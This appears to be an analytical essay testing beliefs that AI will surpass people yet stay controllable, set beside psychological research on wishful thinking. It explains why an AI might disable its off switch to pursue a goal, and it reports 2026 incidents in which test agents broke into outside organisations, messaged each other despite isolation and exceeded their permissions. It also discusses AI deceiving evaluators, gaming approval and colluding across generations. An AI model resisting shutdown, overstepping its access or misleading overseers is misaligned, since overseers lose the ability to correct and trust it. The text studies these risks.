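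Economists also dispute how much of the gap AI has caused. One rival explanation is remote work. Many of the jobs AI can help with are computer jobs that people often do at home, and companies with remote staff may avoid hiring beginners because they are hard to train at a distance. To help separate the two causes, researchers could compare young people in exposed jobs that require them to be in the office with those in exposed jobs they can do at home. If the gap were equally large in both groups, remote work would be a less likely explanation.

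Even large effects in the next few years could look different from full automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from Anthropic, includes an extreme scenario in which output is 32 per cent higher by 2030. In that scenario, wages for cognitive work are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, but other wages grow faster than they otherwise would, and workers move into those jobs. They couldn't do that if machines could do the other jobs too.

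Workers' share of national income is a better test than wages of whether the optimists about jobs are right. Rising wages would not settle the question, because in Korinek and Suh's 20-year simulation wages also rise before they collapse. Workers' share declines only slightly in the simulation where wages keep growing, but in the 20-year one it starts to drop rapidly after about year 14, so even someone tracking it might have only a few years' warning.

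## How to test the belief that AI will surpass people and stay under control

Machines that do all the work can make everyone prosperous only if people control them. Many optimists expect people to keep control even of superintelligence. To test that belief, the technology assumption (T) could be that by the end of 2040 AI systems will be far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The outcome assumption (O) could be that until at least the end of 2050 the people responsible for each of these systems will still be able to stop, change or replace it, even if it acts to prevent them. O sets a low standard for control, because people could meet it and still gradually lose influence through the economy.

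Optimists defend O in several ways, and each defence depends on the technology having different properties. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) lists close versions of all four defences in the table, though he collected them to rebut them.

| Version | Technology assumption | Outcome assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is only a tool** | AI surpasses people but has no goals of its own | It does nothing harmful unless a person uses it to do harm |
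| **It can always be switched off** | AI surpasses people but depends on machines they can reach | Someone notices trouble and switches it off in time |
| **Intelligence brings better morals** | AI surpasses people in moral reasoning too | It sees what is right and acts on it |
| **AI will solve alignment** | AI becomes good at alignment research before it becomes too capable to control | The solution arrives in time, and developers use it |

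### AI is only a tool

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen describes AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. Fortune (2023) reports that he thinks it may be the most powerful technology anyone has ever invented. But he argues that it can't want to kill anyone, because it isn't alive and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes his argument that billions of years of evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, while AI has no such history. He therefore calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error".

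A program can pursue a result without being alive. A chess program has no feelings about its opponent's queen, but it takes the queen when that helps it win. In this sense, a system has a goal if it chooses actions because they lead to a particular result. Andreessen is right that AI lacks the evolutionary history that made animals afraid of death, which many films ignore when they give machines human resentments, but a system without that history can still have goals.

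The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes two claims about such systems. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and that skill doesn't determine what the goal is. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that sufficiently intelligent systems with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same few things are useful for almost any purpose.

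Staying switched on is one of those things. Suppose a company tells an AI system to make as many solar panels as possible over ten years, and the system can make 1,000 a year. After the first year, there is a 50% chance that the company will switch it off. If the system leaves the switch alone, the expected total is 1,000 + 0.5 × 9,000 = 5,500 panels. If it spends half a year disabling the switch, the total is 9,500. The system makes more panels by staying on, so it has a reason to disable the switch even though nobody programmed it to protect itself and it has nothing to fear.

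In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had already applied this reasoning to a chess-playing robot. He argued that, without special precautions, a sufficiently advanced one would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He expected these tendencies in advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

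The company's system would gain nothing by disabling the switch if it valued stopping on request exactly as much as carrying on, or if its goal covered only the next hour. So an advanced AI won't necessarily resist its owners, but the argument shows that harmless-sounding goals aren't enough to prevent resistance and that developers have to do something more. Andreessen's argument doesn't address resistance that comes from a system's goals, because it rules out only self-preservation that comes from evolution.

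Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case that AI is a tool in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. But they doubt that capability has to turn into power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, because people decide what a system can access. They also see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people who use AI.

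Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject T as most people understand it. Their reassurance about control applies to a future without superintelligence, and they don't claim to know what comes after it. If someone accepts Altman's forecast of superintelligence but relies on Narayanan and Kapoor to believe that people will control it, they are taking T from one view of the future and O from another that contradicts it.

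One of the predictions Narayanan and Kapoor made that can test their view is that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out in advance that people often give to charity willingly, so the result doesn't refute their exact prediction. But it counts against the broader idea behind it, that people are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

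Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. But a risk that might be zero still counts until someone has made the measurements. A person who thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 20 per cent should use 10 per cent for now. AI Futures also objects to giving such risks a low priority.

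### It can always be switched off

AI runs on chips in buildings, and the chips stop when someone cuts the power. Engineers also have many ways to stop a system before that becomes necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor mention circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when it passes a preset limit, and the rule of giving each system only the access its task needs. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

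An off switch is useful only if someone notices the problem. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one.) METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. It then moved to contain them, but the attack had ended a week earlier.

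Someone must also be willing to use the switch, and the record of 2026 is more encouraging on this point. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission, and OpenAI stopped that run. Within days it announced a much broader pause in the training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. These decisions must have been expensive. Stopping would be even harder for a hospital or an electricity grid that could no longer operate without the AI.

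Owners can switch off only the copies of an AI system that they control. If a system had copied itself to other people's computers, as Omohundro expects his chess robot to do, its developer could close all of its own data centres without stopping the system.

Using several safeguards together helps, but it helps less if one cause can make them all fail. If three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if there is a 5 per cent chance that the system is capable enough to get past all of them, the chance of total failure is at least 5 per cent, fifty times as high. T makes such shared failure more likely, because a system far more capable than its operators could work out what would alarm them and avoid it until they could no longer intervene.

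Narayanan and Kapoor call deception of this kind an engineering problem. Defenders can examine a system's internal workings, which the system can't do to them, and can use other AI systems to detect lies. These advantages are a good reason to expect that people can usually switch off AI of roughly human ability, but a weaker reason when the system is much better than its overseers at getting round their defences.

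### Greater intelligence brings better morals

Another hope is that a superintelligence will treat people well because it understands morality better than they do. If there are moral truths, a better reasoner should discover more of them, just as it would discover more theorems. People have sometimes changed their behaviour in response to moral arguments, as many opponents of slavery did. AI systems have also learned a lot about human values from human writing.

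Knowing what people value is different from caring about it, though. A fraudster who preys on widows may understand grief and loneliness very well and use that understanding to cheat them. If Bostrom is right that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, a superintelligence could pass any ethics exam and still use its knowledge for some other purpose.

An optimist could fairly reply that Bostrom only describes what is possible, and that developers don't choose AI systems at random from all possible minds. The orthogonality thesis means only that good morals wouldn't come automatically with intelligence, not that a superintelligence would be cruel or indifferent. The optimist therefore needs evidence that training will produce good morals.

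Even a perfectly moral AI might not stay under control. Suppose it concluded that people treat farm animals terribly and closed every factory farm without asking anyone. It might be right about the animals, but O would be false because people would have lost the power to decide. A moral AI might let people switch it off out of respect for their choices, or it might refuse because it could do more good by staying on. Someone who relies on this version should decide whether she expects AI to be good or to be controllable, because an argument for one may be an argument against the other.

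### The case that control is easy

Much depends on how well developers can shape what an AI system pursues. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that developers can do this far more precisely than anyone can shape a person, and they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Steven Byrnes quotes their main arguments and disputes several in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

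Belrose and Pope compare AI with children. Parents can't see inside a child's brain or adjust it, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, and most children still grow up reasonably kind. Developers have much better tools. They can read and change every number in an AI system, control everything it sees, and reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. They train it by *gradient descent*, which adjusts these numbers in small steps that improve its results. Belrose and Pope argue that a secret plan to kill people would use circuitry that could be used to improve its results, so training would remove the plan.

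Byrnes agrees that developers can read every number, but says that they can't yet tell what the numbers mean. Aeroplane designers can probably find out fairly quickly why a plane tends to tilt left in thin air, but a satisfying explanation of why a chatbot always answers "apple" and never "banana" to some question might take decades of work. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* also warns that having a system's numbers is far from understanding it. Another researcher, Kaj Sotala, replied in the comments on Byrnes's post that less than a decade might be enough for good explanations. Direct access is an advantage, but it will be much more useful if developers learn to recognise dangerous plans.

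The comparison with children is also disputed. Byrnes thinks human kindness comes mostly from innate drives, not from parents, and nobody understands those drives well enough to build them into AI. One of his commenters adds that some people become sociopaths after a normal upbringing. As for secret plans, Byrnes points out that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. Belrose replied that nobody should expect the brain to erase every secret desire, and that developers have options parents lack, such as interrupting an AI's reasoning, making it explain itself in words, or returning it to an earlier state.

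Byrnes and Belrose disagree about how widely the argument applies. Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to work quite differently from today's chatbots and to keep learning while it is in use. This learning would change the system, so a test result might be out of date within a day. Belrose denies that her case depends on chatbots. She says developers could include this learning in their experiments and observe how the system changes in different environments.

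A commenter on Byrnes's post accepts most of the advantages that Belrose and Pope describe, and is very optimistic about systems that aren't much smarter than the smartest people, but objects that training rewards answers that look good to human evaluators. Suppose the evaluators press a thumbs-up button whenever an answer pleases them. During training, pleasing them and getting the button pressed always lead to the same reward, so a system could learn to pursue either. The difference would appear later, if the system found a way to get the button pressed without pleasing anyone. A system much smarter than its evaluators could also earn their approval with work that contained errors they couldn't find. Much of the evidence for easy control therefore comes from systems weaker than the ones T is about.

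Byrnes is more pessimistic than Belrose and Pope for two main reasons. He expects future AI to work differently from today's chatbots, and he thinks a technical solution doesn't help if people don't use it. He expects some people to build AI that ruthlessly pursues a result, whether to make money, to win a war or just to see what happens. Suppose 1,000 organisations run powerful systems, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing control in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. One failure need not be a catastrophe, because everyone else would have powerful AI to defend themselves with, but it would make O, as stated above, false.

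### AI will solve the alignment problem in time

One version of this belief is that if people can't solve alignment quickly enough, perhaps AI can. AI could run experiments day and night, and developers could make thousands of copies of an AI that is good at research. For this to work, AI has to become useful for alignment research before it becomes too capable to control, the solution has to arrive in time, and developers have to use it.

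The plan to have AI work out how to keep AI under control looks circular. The AI must be very capable to contribute something people couldn't have found themselves, and people must know that it isn't misleading them before they can rely on its contribution. But finding out whether a very capable AI is misleading them is a large part of the problem they want it to solve. A weak AI is safe to ask but may not know the answer.

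Defenders reply that people don't have to trust the AI if they can check its work. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It takes some effort to discover which two prime numbers multiply to make 8,633, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 is right, even if they don't trust the person who gave them the answer. Some alignment research is also easier to check than to do. An AI could write a proof that a computer can verify, or find a flaw in a model that people can then reproduce. In another comment on Byrnes's post, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that such a plan doesn't require people to align AI of roughly human ability first, only to get enough useful work out of it at low enough risk.

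Belrose and Pope extend this into a series of steps. In a passage that Greenblatt quotes, they argue that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, perhaps indefinitely. Greenblatt accepts the argument if each generation can make sure that the next is truly aligned, but not if people merely prevent each generation from doing harm while using its work. In that case, the AI systems might co-operate until they reached tasks that people couldn't oversee, then turn against people.

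The steps also have to be very reliable. If each generation has a 0.95 probability of success, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Keeping the total risk down to 1 per cent would require a probability of about 0.999 at each step. The true risk could be lower than this calculation suggests, because a later generation might repair an earlier mistake, or higher, because a generation with a hidden flaw might pass it on to all later ones.

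The most important question about any alignment method is whether it will still work on systems more capable than any it has been tested on, and nobody can test that until such a system exists. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* notes that humanity's first scientific theories have often failed under new conditions, and that with superintelligence there might be no chance to correct the error.

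Time is the other difficulty. Greenblatt considers the possibility that making an AI safe when it is just one step smarter than people would take the equivalent of 500 years of work by 300 of the best safety researchers. That is 150,000 years of work, so to finish in two years, AI would have to do the work of 75,000 such researchers. He is still somewhat optimistic, if developers can delay more capable systems by one to three years at the critical point. Vladimir Nesov replied that the same AI could also speed up work on more dangerous systems, and that speeding up every side of a close race doesn't make it safer.

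So far, AI is better at carrying out research than at judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In both case studies the agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected the results. Repeating one of the studies with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a similar result. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the questions weren't specifically about alignment. But the results are worrying for this version of the belief, because alignment research would also need someone to recognise convincing work that is wrong.

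The technology is improving quickly, though. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the intern's successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. Anthropic is working on the problem more directly, and described its own automated alignment researchers in August 2026. Anyone judging such work should ask who chose the question, how people scored the answers, and whether the method also worked on problems that the agents hadn't practised on. A high score on a well-defined task shows that an agent can optimise the score, but it doesn't show whether the score measures what people need, which is the circular part of the problem.

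### What AI agents did in 2026

AI agents have acted without permission in other cases besides the attack on Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had found that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during incorrectly configured tests. The incidents dated back to April, and harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

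According to The Next Web (September 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 6.3 per cent. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the public can't use Astra without those safeguards. But if models became better behaved as they became more capable, we would expect the newer model to do this less often, and it did so more than four times as often.

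None of this shows that the agents wanted power or feared being switched off. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would score them. That attack and Anthropic's incidents both happened during hacking tests, so they are weaker evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work such as accounting. Still, breaking into a company to learn about a test is the kind of intermediate goal Bostrom describes, because nobody gave the agents that goal and it was useful for the one they had.

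Other events of the year support the optimists. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that a system like this would fail its early tests and that its developers would hold it back. But they expected those tests to take place where little could go wrong, and in 2026 some of the tests harmed outside organisations.

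Anthropic also rated the risk from Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, as "low". This is evidence that a very capable model doesn't have to be dangerous. However, the rating comes from the company that sells the model. Opus 5.5 is also still well short of superintelligence, so even if the rating is correct, the risk from a system built in 2040 could be high.

Optimists can also hope that small failures will teach developers how to avoid large ones. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, discuss this argument, which the AI researcher Rohin Shah made in an interview. Shah put the chance that things would go well by default at about 90 per cent. They reply that nobody knows how a future system might fail. The events of 2026 partly support each side. Developers responded to small failures by pausing training and announcing new safeguards. But OpenAI restarted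 its largest planned run on 28 August, and a little over three weeks later an agent in one of its training runs again went beyond what it was allowed to do.

### Estimating the whole belief

Someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor might give T a probability of 0.1 or less, and someone impressed by recent progress might give it 0.6. For O given T, someone who agrees with Belrose and Pope might choose 0.95 rather than 0.99, because their 1 per cent was for extinction and people could lose control without dying out. Someone who agrees with Byrnes that a takeover is likely might choose 0.3. Multiplying these probabilities gives the belief that AI will surpass people by 2040 and stay under control a probability between 0.03 and 0.57.

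This range is so wide partly because the belief can be false in two very different ways. If T is false, superintelligence doesn't arrive by 2040, and people have more time to prepare for it. If T is true and O is false, people lose control. It is therefore worth calculating the chance of that second result separately:

$$P(T \text{ and not } O) = P(T) \times \bigl(1 - P(O \mid T)\bigr)$$

With the same estimates, the probability lies between 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median estimate for extinction or a similar loss of power was 10 per cent, which is within this range, although that question had no 2050 deadline.

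Higher scores on tests of ability should raise the estimated probability that AI will surpass people, but not the probability that it will stay under control if it does. The best evidence for control would be experiments in which people reliably caught an AI trying to mislead them about a task it did better than they could.

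## How to tell whether wishful thinking supports a belief

Two people can read the same evidence about AI and put the chance of keeping control at 0.3 and 0.95. Either may have good reasons or may have started from the answer they wanted. Wishful thinking makes a person's confidence much weaker evidence for a belief, since she might have been just as confident if the facts had been different. The belief may still be true, because people sometimes want things that are going to happen anyway.

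Psychologists have tested several ways that hopes and feelings might distort a forecast. Most of their experiments concern illnesses, accidents or card games, so applying the results to AI usually requires an inference.

### Expecting to be luckier than other people

In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how likely they were, compared with their classmates, to experience each of 42 events. On average, they rated themselves more likely than others to experience good events, such as owning a home or living past 80, and less likely to experience bad ones. The students couldn't all be luckier than average, so Weinstein concluded they were unrealistically optimistic.

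Later studies typically used a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: A cautionary note* (2011) that people with no bias can produce Weinstein's pattern. Harris and colleagues illustrate this with lung cancer, which about 6 per cent of people in Britain get. If 100 people knew their own futures perfectly, the six who will get the disease would circle +3, and the other 94 might circle −1. The average would be (6 × 3 − 94 × 1) ÷ 100 = −0.76, which looks like optimism although everyone is right. To bring the average to zero, the six would have to circle a number nearly 16 times as far from zero as the others did, but the scale only goes up to +3.

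Rare good events help separate the two explanations. Most people won't experience them, so the same arithmetic makes unbiased people look pessimistic, whereas people with a real optimism bias should look optimistic. Several studies have found apparent pessimism about rare good events, which supports Harris and Hahn. This finding also fits a third explanation, that people think about their own chances and forget that other people's are just as low or high. That would be a real mistake, but wishful thinking wouldn't be the cause.

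FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a 2020 study repeated another of Weinstein's experiments and found the same pattern, though weaker. But a study that uses the same comparative ratings can't show whether optimism or arithmetic produces them.

In polls about AI, most American workers similarly expect fewer jobs but aren't very worried about losing their own. As with lung cancer, most of them could be right about their own jobs. The beliefs about disease, work and control concern everyone, so comparative optimism can support them only indirectly. For example, someone might accept that full automation would make the owners of machines rich and other people poor, but still look forward to it because she assumes she will be an owner.

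Weinstein's second study suggests a way to check such an assumption. He had students list the factors that affected their own chances, and gave the lists to other students. Those who read the lists became less optimistic, perhaps because they saw that other people also had reasons to expect good luck, though some optimism remained. The would-be owner could likewise ask how a neighbour with the same savings would describe his own prospects.

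### Learning more from good news than from bad

People who start with reasonable estimates could still become too optimistic by paying more attention to good news than to bad. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, reported that people do this. According to Scientific American's *Neural Responses Reveal Our Optimistic Bent*, the researchers asked 19 people aged 19 to 27 to estimate their chances of experiencing each of 80 unfavourable events, such as catching a disease. After each estimate, the participants saw how common the event was among people like them, and later they estimated their own chances again. They changed their estimates more when the event was less common than they had thought. Fifteen of the 19 participants (79 per cent) showed this effect.

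A habit like this could keep someone optimistic no matter how much balanced evidence they saw. Suppose a translator reads reports that alternately imply a 30 and a 70 per cent chance that AI will end her career. She moves halfway towards each good report and a quarter of the way towards each bad one. Her estimate eventually swings between 38 and 46 per cent, always below the reports' average of 50.

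Punit Shah and colleagues argue in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the uneven updating is a statistical artefact, and they found no evidence of it in five experiments. One of their objections is that the original method can mistake good news for bad. Suppose a woman thinks that her own chance of being robbed is 10 per cent, because she lives in a quiet village, and that the average person's is 40 per cent. She then learns that the average is really 30 per cent. This is good news for her, because robbery is rarer than she thought, but the original method treats it as bad news because 30 is more than 10. If her odds are still one-sixth of the average person's, as they were in her first estimates, she should lower her own chance to about 7 per cent. The original method would then count her as having ignored bad news.

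Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, reply that few answers are misclassified in this way, and that the bias remained in two earlier studies that classified answers correctly. But in a later experiment by the same researchers, a quarter of the answers about neutral events would have changed category under the alternative method.

Garrett and Sharot object in turn that Shah and colleagues' experiments used mostly uncommon events. Suppose an event happens to 20 per cent of people, and participants guess at random between 0 and 100. Guesses that are too high will be 40 points too high on average, while guesses that are too low will be only 10 points too low. If everyone then moves halfway to the truth, people who guessed too high will move 20 points on average, and people who guessed too low will move 5. This difference looks like optimism if the event is an illness,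 but pessimism if it is a prize. In 1,000 simulated experiments with random guesses, lists of mostly uncommon events always produced a false bias, while lists centred on 50 per cent did so only about 5 per cent of the time.

To avoid this problem, they first surveyed 227 people to find out how common certain everyday events were, such as discovering a new song or arguing with a relative. They then asked other people about the chance of these events happening to them in the coming month. Participants still learned more from good news than from bad news, whether the events were pleasant or unpleasant. But *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* mentions another study that found this bias only for unpleasant events.

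Asking about events that nobody cares about tests more directly whether hope causes uneven updating. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported uneven updating for such events too, which would suggest that desire doesn't explain it. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, asked 100 people about events such as buying laundry detergent and found no unevenness. They also argue that three of Burton and colleagues' four methods don't show it in Burton's own data. Much of this debate is between the same two groups of researchers, who reject each other's methods. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* sensibly suggests that the two groups run an experiment together.

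Applying the optimistic update bias to AI is an inference, and a weaker one for beliefs about society than for personal beliefs. *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) found that the bias was robust when people estimated their own risks, but that their earlier beliefs could explain it when they estimated risks for the whole population. So even researchers who argue that the bias is real provide better evidence that it could support "AI won't take my job" than "AI will end disease".

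People may also react too weakly to both good and bad news. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* compared how much people revised their beliefs with how much the evidence justified, and found widespread "conservatism", meaning that people revised their beliefs too little. Someone who ignores a failed drug trial might therefore have ignored a successful one too.

### Wanting an outcome and expecting it

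None of these studies directly tests whether wanting something makes it seem more likely. To find out, researchers have to change what people want while keeping the evidence the same. Many have done this with a deck of cards. Participants know what proportion of the cards are marked, and some of them will win money if a marked card comes up. All of them then predict whether one will. When half the cards are marked, people predict a marked card much more often if they would profit from it.

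Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed the research in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* and concluded that the evidence that desires bias optimism is limited, although the idea is popular. Massey and colleagues (2011) quote them as calling the evidence "surprisingly thin". Krizan and Windschitl also discuss how a desire might make people less optimistic. For example, a patient who badly wants good test results might prepare herself for bad ones.

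The card experiments are weaker evidence of wishful thinking than they seem, because people can predict an outcome without believing it is more likely. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions* (2010), Paul Windschitl and colleagues propose that people often judge the odds realistically but guess the outcome they want when they have to choose. Someone who knows that half of the cards are marked has no better reason to say "unmarked" than "marked", so she may as well name the card that pays. Krizan and Windschitl's review, *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, also reports that desires affect outright predictions and probability judgments differently.

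More recent experiments have strengthened the case for wishful thinking. *Not by desire alone* reports that researchers have found it when they assigned people's desires at random, and when they paid up to $50 for accuracy. Random assignment matters because expectations can also cause desires. People may become fans of a football team because they expect it to do well, or choose to work on AI because they expect it to do great good. Their hopes would then match their expectations without having caused them. Paying for accuracy also makes it less likely that people are only cheering for their side. Massey and colleagues suggest that experience may help people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones without making them less optimistic.

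Another idea is that high stakes make both good and bad outcomes seem more likely. That could explain why both paradise and extinction seem plausible to people who think about AI, but FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* records that a 2016 attempt to reproduce the main experiment failed.

Wishes can influence beliefs about AI more easily than predictions about a deck of cards, because nobody knows the odds for AI and there are respectable arguments for very different estimates. Wishes probably have some effect on beliefs about AI, though the experiments don't show how much. Wishes could also shift the technology assumption in either direction. A cancer patient may want to believe that AI will soon transform medicine, while an illustrator who dreads competition may want to believe that AI has stopped improving.

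Asking for a probability as well as a prediction can help show whether wishful thinking supports a belief. Someone asked whether AI will cure most cancers by 2036 may answer "yes" because she has to choose an answer and prefers that one. If she then puts the chance at 20 per cent, her estimate may be quite realistic, and only her "yes" was hopeful.

### Predicting AI in time to save one's own life

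Researchers have tested AI forecasts for one form of wishful thinking. In 2007, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly proposed the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive at about the latest date they could still be alive to benefit. He named it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the author Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. The predicted dates reportedly matched the years the predictors would turn 70. But the story is third-hand, and Kelly says the data no longer exist.

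Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on predictions of human-level AI made since the 1950s. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of these predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. An earlier version of the analysis, in *AI timeline predictions*, found 6 out of 37 (16 per cent).

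As a baseline for those shares, suppose the predicted dates were spread evenly from 30 years before the predictor's death to 30 years after it. A sixth of them, or about nine of the 55, would then fall within five years of the death. The actual count of 12 is only slightly higher, and chance could easily account for the difference.

AI Impacts checked a later version of the data in another way. If the law held, a 70-year-old would expect AI to arrive much sooner than a 30-year-old would, so age would have a strong negative correlation with the number of years people expected to wait. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

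These results count against the idea that people adjust their forecasts to fit their own lifespans, but they don't rule out wishful thinking in general. A 40-year-old who hopes that AI will save her life would presumably prefer it in ten years rather than at the last possible moment. AI Impacts also points out that human-level AI wouldn't necessarily save anyone from death, whereas copying a mind might, so the law could still hold for predictions about mind copying. The predictions that Armstrong and Sotala used were all made by 2012, and many forecasts are now much shorter. Hassabis, who is about 50, expects AGI within three years, for example.

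The same paper also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like other people's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the analysis had used the wrong spreadsheet column to identify experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The error doesn't affect their test of the law. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54 per cent of those by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. AGI researchers may expect their goal sooner because they want it, or people who expect it soon may be more likely to work on it. The data were also very sparse.

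A better test, suggested by AI Impacts, is to check whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. Between two rounds of recent surveys, AI researchers came to expect full automation sooner but also became more worried about extinction. If hope largely determined their forecasts, greater worry should have made them expect automation later. This is only a rough test, because it compares groups rather than individuals, and the two rounds didn't necessarily include the same people.

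### Letting one feeling answer two questions

Someone who likes a technology may think it is both more useful and safer than it is, even if they don't want any particular outcome. Psychologists call this the *affect heuristic*, which means judging both the benefits and the risks of something by a general good or bad feeling about it.

Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000. They asked people to rate the risks and benefits of various technologies and activities, and gave some of them very little time. People tended to rate the things they considered beneficial as less risky, especially when they had to hurry. In a second experiment, people read about either the risks or the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Those who read that its benefits were large tended to lower their estimates of its risks, despite reading nothing new about them.

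People might link benefits with safety for reasons other than their feelings, because the two sometimes do go together. A car maker that builds reliable engines may also build good brakes, so a buyer who learns that the engines are reliable can reasonably expect better brakes. The effect of time pressure is harder to explain this way, since people in a hurry have no additional evidence about how risks and benefits are related.

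The risks and benefits of very capable AI probably rise together, because the biology behind new cures can also produce weapons. A person who judges the risk by her good feeling about the cures will think the risk falls as the benefits grow, so she will become more confident of the outcome assumption as she imagines more powerful technology. The affect heuristic could therefore explain why people miss that a belief is unrealistic on its own terms.

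That is an inference, and the polls don't fit its simplest version, because many people expect both large benefits and large risks from AI. To measure the affect heuristic properly, researchers would have to give people new information about only AI's benefits and see whether their estimates of its risks changed.

### Expecting other people to come round

Many good outcomes depend on what other people decide, and people may expect others to agree with them eventually. Rogers, Moore and Norton reported in 2017 that people on opposite sides of a question tended to expect opinion to move towards their own view. Their six studies covered political views, scientific beliefs and matters of taste. The effect was stronger than the better-known tendency to overestimate how many people already agree, and it was strongest when people considered their view a matter of fact.

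People who expect others to eventually agree with them are sometimes right, as were Americans who supported same-sex marriage in 1995 and thought the public would come to support it too. But when people on both sides expect to win the same argument, at least one side must be wrong, and they can't tell which from how obviously right they feel.

Applying this to AI is also an inference, but it could affect many of the outcome assumptions. A person who thinks that sharing the wealth from automation is plainly fair may assume that voters and owners will come to agree. Someone convinced that superintelligence needs strict controls may assume that every government will agree in time. Enthusiasts may expect the public to like AI better once people get used to it, although American adults became much more concerned about it between 2021 and 2023 and have stayed that way. Each of these beliefs needs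 a reason why people who now disagree would change their minds.

### Biases among AI developers

Developers' judgments matter more than most people's, because developers decide whether a system is safe to release. In *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, cut from a 2018 draft and published several years later, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described the biases that he thought would affect them. He worried that developers might not realise that a system was powerful enough to escape human control, or might realise this but overestimate how well they had aligned it. He argued that without an established science for testing such systems, developers would have to rely on intuition.

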